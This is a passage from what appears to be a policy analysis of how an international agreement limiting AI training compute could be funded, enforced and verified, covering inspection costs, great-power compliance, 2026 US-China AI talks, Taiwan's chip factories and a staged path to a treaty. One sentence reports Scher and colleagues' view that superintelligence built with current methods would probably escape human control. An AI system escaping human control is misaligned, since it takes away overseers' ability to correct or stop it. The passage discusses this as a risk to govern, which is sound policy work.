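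Charging for each inspection could also distort the inspectors' choices. If the agency earned money from each visit, operators would suspect it of making unnecessary ones, and a small country might admit fewer inspectors to save money. A flat annual fee avoids both problems. The agency could charge separately for an inspection that confirms a breach. Dividing the OPCW's verification budget by the 210 industrial inspections it plans for 2026 gives an average of about $180,000 per inspection, though that budget also pays for other work. The firm in B earns that much from the cluster in a day and a half.

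The Security Council eventually made Iraq pay for its own weapons inspections. In 1991 the Council held Iraq liable for the full cost of disarming it, but Iraq didn't pay, and the inspection body, UNSCOM, relied largely on gifts and frozen Iraqi assets. From late 1996 Iraq could sell oil through a UN account, and the Council set aside 0.8% of the revenue for the inspectors, or roughly $500 million on total sales of about $64 billion. This steady income helped UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, hire its own staff.

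But the UN could deduct the money only because it controlled the account. A similar deduction from the rent on the cluster in C would be about $350,000 a year, and someone would have to control the firm's income to collect it. Iraqis also paid for inspections while they were suffering under the embargo, which made the charge look like further punishment. A treaty that charges companies would be easier to defend than one that takes a share of a whole country's export earnings.

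### Coalitions and their bystanders

States that take enforcement measures usually pay for them directly. If five governments stop selling chips to another country, their companies lose the sales and their customs officers have to watch for smuggling. This arrangement doesn't rely on a common fund, so one government can't stop the others by withholding its dues. But each government has a reason to let the others bear the losses, especially the one whose companies sell the most chips, since it has the most to lose.

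Partners can share these costs. The 1991 Gulf War cost the United States roughly $61 billion, and other governments covered about $54 billion of that. Similar payments could help a small exporter join a ban on sales to C, but the governments that paid would expect a say in how long the ban lasted.

Countries outside the coalition can lose money too. Article 50 of the UN Charter lets a state with special economic problems caused by Security Council measures consult the Council, but gives it no right to payment. Twenty-one states asked for help under this article because of the embargo on Iraq. A separate UN commission later paid about $52 billion, mostly from Iraqi oil revenue, to people, companies and governments harmed by Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but it excluded losses caused only by the embargo. If cutting off C harmed a neighbour that rents computing power there, the neighbour would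 probably have to rely on the coalition's goodwill for compensation. The neighbour might then help C evade the measures.

Compensation for mistakes is the cost most likely to overwhelm an agency's budget. The cluster in C is small, but a data centre with 100,000 H100s would earn $6 million a day at the same rent of $2.50 per chip-hour. A wrongful 30-day pause would therefore cost its owner $180 million, nearly twice the OPCW's annual budget. An agency that had to pay such a claim from its own funds might hesitate to pause any large site, even on good evidence.

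Members could promise in advance to share the cost of any award according to the normal scale. The agency wouldn't need to hold the money, and its inspectors could judge the evidence without worrying about the budget. But a company with a valid claim would have to wait for payment from the same governments that pay their ordinary contributions late.

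## Could enforcement bind the most powerful states?

Large members can pay a compute agency late. Those with a veto, in the Security Council or under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, can also block action against themselves. Critics can therefore object that joint enforcement would bind only weaker states.

The objection matters a great deal for compute, because most of it would be beyond enforcement if Washington protected just five US companies. Suppose a council orders the hypothetical state C to stop the 15-day run to 10^24 FLOP on its 2,000 chips. OpenAI could do the same amount of computation in about 25 minutes with the compute it used at the end of 2025. C's government could reasonably ask why the council had started with C.

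Great powers have often ignored rulings against them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling void. The NPT's own rules favour the great powers, requiring most members to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material but letting the five recognised nuclear powers choose which sites to open to inspectors.

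The record in trade disputes is more mixed, and a great power may comply if the other side can do it enough damage. In 2007 WTO arbitrators ruled that Antigua and Barbuda could retaliate against US restrictions on online gambling, but only up to $21 million a year, and the United States kept the restrictions. But in December 2003 President George W. Bush withdrew tariffs on steel after the United States lost a WTO case and the EU threatened to tax about $2.2 billion of US exports.

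Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could damage the United States by stopping deliveries, since US chip designers depend on their factories and machines. They could do this without a vote in any council. But all three rely on the United States for their defence, and US companies would keep the chips they already had, so these suppliers would probably use their leverage only in an extreme case.

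### Do the great powers want an agreement?

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments will almost never agree on meaningful rules before advanced AI arrives. The United States can regulate its own companies through state or federal law, so it needs little from other countries on AI. It usually wants other things from allies, such as manufacturing or military bases. A plan led by China would fail too, because governments that supported it might lose access to US chips and models. Both powers would also have to reveal secrets to inspectors. Other countries have little to bargain with and, in Leicht's view, know and care less about AI than the two governments they would like to restrain.

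As evidence, Leicht points to the reaction to the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. If governments had understood how much AI would matter, he argues, India would have fought its place in the second tier and the EU would have protested loudly against its members being split between tiers. Most governments did little. He also expects governments to change their aims as they learn more. The EU's AI Act began as technical product regulation and nearly failed once AI became a major political issue.

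Later events have supported Leicht's point about leverage more than his point about awareness. By November 2026, Singapore was asking the United States for "trusted access", Malaysia was planning a disclosure law, and 22 leaders had signed a statement calling for international oversight. But Singapore stayed on the US list of higher-risk countries, and neither the United States nor China signed the statement.

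Leicht recommends preparing for narrow agreements that governments reach after a shock, such as a serious cyberattack using AI. Experts would draft short proposals in advance, and leaders could adopt parts of them at a crisis meeting. His model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and won support from Russia and China, though he admits it didn't last.

This approach has a practical limit for compute. Leaders could agree on a cap on training overnight, but inspectors couldn't enforce it without knowing where the chips were. Scher and Thiergart think a register of chips would take up to a year, so even governments that accept Leicht's forecast have a reason to build one early.

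### Restraint that either side can end

Supporters of an agreement can reply that great powers can enforce it on each other without an authority above them. Each can check the other's compliance and stop complying if the other cheats. This can work as long as both gain from restraint.

Leicht's own opening example supports this reply. In 1922 Britain could no longer afford a naval arms race and the United States had little need for more ships, so they and three other powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their battleships. The limits lasted until Japan left at the end of 1936. Under New START, their 2010 treaty on nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia admitted each other's inspectors for nearly a decade, although no court or council could have forced them to. They carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted the visits in 2020, and Russia suspended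 its participation in 2023.

How quickly such an arrangement must detect cheating depends on the gain from cheating and the chance that the agreement will collapse anyway. Suppose restraint is worth one unit a month to each government. A government that secretly breaks the limit gains three extra units a month until its rival finds out, and then restraint ends for good. Suppose also that the agreement has a 2% chance of collapsing each month for unrelated reasons. Cheating then leaves the government better off only if it stays hidden for more than 14 months. If cheating brings nine extra units a month, the threshold falls to just over five months. If the gain is three units but the chance of collapse is 10% a month, three hidden months are enough, because the cheater has less future cooperation to lose.

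Good monitoring can therefore replace much of the need for trust, but the calculation assumes that the rival can still respond after it discovers the cheating. If a secret project gave one country permanent dominance, ending the agreement would not punish it. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins" ("super intelligence", his administration's new term for AI). A leader who believes this has a strong reason to cheat and to expect others to cheat. Scher and colleagues think that nobody would win, because superintelligence built with current methods would probably escape human control. A leader who agreed would see nothing to gain from breaking the limit. Whether two powers can restrain each other therefore depends heavily on which of these beliefs their leaders hold.

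The right to leave also differs in practice between strong and weak states. The draft treaty requires a member to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over or permanently disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military force if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would deter a weak state, but nobody could make the United States give up its data centres.

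Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and mention North Korea's exit from the NPT. They raise the option of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where other members could seize or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. This would give host countries some power over the strongest members, so the United States and China would be reluctant to move their best chips abroad.

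### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), China's account adds that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

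In mid-November, VOA cited a Reuters report that an emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents was not yet operational. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed the mechanism in September. Senior officials were still contacting each other directly. Bessent expected the next talks to cover how the two governments would warn each other of safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

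Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) has Xi urging both countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions.

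Trump's own remarks went further but were less precise. In Shenzhen he called minimal safeguards positive, then said that he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Back in Washington he spoke of "joint guardrails", and he told a Fox News correspondent that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", Frudd reports.

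| Subject | Agreed by both governments | Discussed, or claimed by one side |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A dialogue on AI | Sharing methods for testing advanced systems |
| Incidents | A communication channel | How an emergency mechanism would work |
| Military use | Nothing in writing | Human involvement in military decisions |
| Safeguards | General support for human control | "Joint guardrails", which neither side has defined |
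| Limits on compute, or inspections | Nothing announced | No offer made public |

The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that at the same summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI. This doesn't strictly contradict his talk of guardrails, since two governments can make a deal without creating a global regulator, and it fits Leicht's prediction that Washington would accept only bilateral bargains. The policy seems to rule out an agency with its own inspectors.

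China's language is friendlier to international institutions. In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He offered to help developing countries build AI capabilities, and later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. He asked for wider access to AI in these speeches but didn't offer to limit training in China or admit foreign inspectors. Wider access would help a country that can't buy the best chips, while a freeze on training might leave it behind. Before the September summit Trump claimed that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

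Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, which enikos.gr's *G20* described on 4 December as upcoming. They will have to divide their attention there between AI and trade. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that tariff cuts remain unfinished and a trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the United States had also cut back the summit's wider agenda.

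American policy could still change. In July 2026 staff at AI companies wrote a letter urging Washington to support international tools for pacing AI development. The letter doesn't bind their employers, but it weakens the claim that everyone in the industry opposes limits. In November Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A formal treaty would be harder than a change of policy, because two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

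### Why would other countries join?

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to follow if the United States and China lead. Besides avoiding sanctions, those countries might join for access to chips, for security or for a vote on the rules.

Access to chips is probably the strongest of these incentives for C, whose data centre industry would shrink without new hardware. The incentive is weaker if C can buy chips elsewhere. Bessent thinks China's chips are probably many years behind. He also said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they are allowed to buy, as China tries to build its own supply. If those efforts succeed, C could buy Chinese chips instead, unless China joins the agreement, which would leave C with almost no other suppliers.

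Security guarantees would appeal to countries that fear a powerful neighbour or an AI-driven attack. But many of them are already allied with the United States, and a guarantee is less reassuring if the guarantor might break the rules itself.

Giving other members a vote would be a larger concession for the great powers, and the draft treaty gives those members very little say. The United States and China could amend the treaty by agreeing between themselves, and the amendment would bind every member. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and make recommendations, which the Executive Council could ignore. Suppose a country joined when the training limit was 10^24 FLOP, and the council later lowered it to 10^23. The country would have to either accept the new limit or leave the treaty and lose its large clusters.

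Countries that fear foreign control have good reason to stay out of a treaty that two other governments could rewrite. India prefers flexible rules that suit local needs to strict uniform ones, according to The Daily Jagran. It signed the San Francisco Declaration, which left each country in control of its own policies, but it would find such a treaty much harder to accept.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the council could later add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. That would favour the Netherlands and South Korea over C. A compromise could let a majority of the other members block amendments, while the United States and China kept their vetoes over findings against themselves. C still couldn't punish a great power, but the rules it had accepted wouldn't change without broad support.

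### Taiwan

No agreement on chip production can work without covering TSMC's factories in Taiwan. But China claims Taiwan as its own territory, so Taiwan probably couldn't sign a treaty under its own name.

The nuclear arrangement that the draft treaty takes as its model has dealt with the problem of Taiwan's legal status for more than 50 years. Taiwan's government ratified the NPT in 1970, but the UN gave China's seat to Beijing the following year. The IAEA kept inspecting under a 1971 agreement with Taiwan and the United States, without first requiring that Taiwan's status be settled. It describes its relations with Taiwan as non-governmental.

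The inspections didn't prevent every violation. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, fled to the United States with evidence of secret weapons work. Washington pressed Taiwan to close the research reactor involved, and Taiwan did. The IAEA had the right to inspect, but stopping the programme took the influence of the United States, on which Taiwan depended for security and nuclear fuel.

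A similar agreement could let inspectors count chips at TSMC without calling Taiwan a state. However, the United States is also home to TSMC's biggest customers, so Beijing wouldn't trust a count that depended on Washington. Taiwan would hardly welcome Chinese officials into its most valuable factories. Both might accept inspectors from other countries. IAEA rules let a government reject individual inspectors, and Taiwan could have the same right.

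The draft treaty's technical body must pass everything it receives to both the United States and China, so China would receive detailed production data from TSMC. China would also help decide how many chips Taiwan's factories could make, while Taiwan would have no vote. A Taiwan agreement would need to restrict what inspectors pass on, perhaps to the number, type and destination of finished chips.

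The politics of an agreement may be harder to settle than its legal form. At Shenzhen, Xi asked the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said his country doesn't support Taiwanese independence, according to Global Times. If compute talks became serious, Beijing could ask for political concessions on Taiwan in return for limits on AI. Taiwan would then have a reason to oppose an agreement even if it had no objection to counting chips.

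### Which steps work without trust?

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe six stages leading from today's situation to their treaty and beyond. They present these as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. One can gauge how much trust each stage needs by asking what an honest government would lose if its rival cheated.

| Stage | Main steps | Loss if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
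| 1. Foundations | Joint declaration on AI; early research on verification | Small, since neither side has given up much |
| 2. Transparency | Secure channels; yearly disclosures; notice of large training runs | Moderate: the rival learns more than it reveals |
| 3. Commitments | Negotiations; tests of methods for checking chip use | Small, since no limits apply yet |
| 4. Agreement | Training limits, chip register and inspections | Large if the cheating stays hidden for long |
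| 5. Preparation | Research on how to build superintelligence safely | Large, since the research could help a secret project |
| 6. Construction | Superintelligence, with safeguards | Possibly irreversible |

The declaration in the first stage would include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, financial systems or elections. Nobody could reliably verify compliance, because an attacker can hide its identity and its use of AI. But a government would give up little by making the promise, and it could keep its defences in place if it suspected cheating. The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen would belong in this declaration if the two governments wrote it down. It would extend a 2024 agreement between them to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

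The incident channel belongs to the second stage. It needs little trust, since a government that receives a warning can check it or ignore it. The yearly disclosures are riskier. Each government would tell the other in confidence what its most important AI systems can do, what hardware they use and where its data centres are. Satellites could confirm the locations of large sites, but a government could understate what its systems can do. Exchanging the locations first would let both sides test each other's honesty before revealing anything more sensitive.

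Tests of verification methods are perhaps the best investment for governments that distrust each other, because no government has to accept a limit until it has seen the checks work. The tests could begin with older chips in a building that holds no secrets. Scher and colleagues put research on verification in the first stage and joint tests in the third. Harack and colleagues expect the technology to take about five years, which is a good reason to start the tests at once.

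The fourth stage is the treaty itself. A suspicious government could join if it expected to discover cheating in time to catch up, so the treaty would be safer if each side kept data centres that it could quickly return to large training runs. But this spare capacity would also help a government that planned to break the treaty.

In the fifth stage, counting chips would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, and that those critical to the most advanced work probably number in the hundreds. They propose interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing US and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. They admit that a small team using ordinary hardware might escape notice, so each government would have to worry that some of its rival's safety researchers were secretly working on more capable AI.

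The plan is least detailed about the sixth stage, in which "the world" would put the safety solutions into practice. It doesn't specify who would build or control the first superintelligence. If one government did both, its rival could no longer protect itself by leaving the treaty. The two powers would need to share control of the project from the start, but their incident channel is not yet running.
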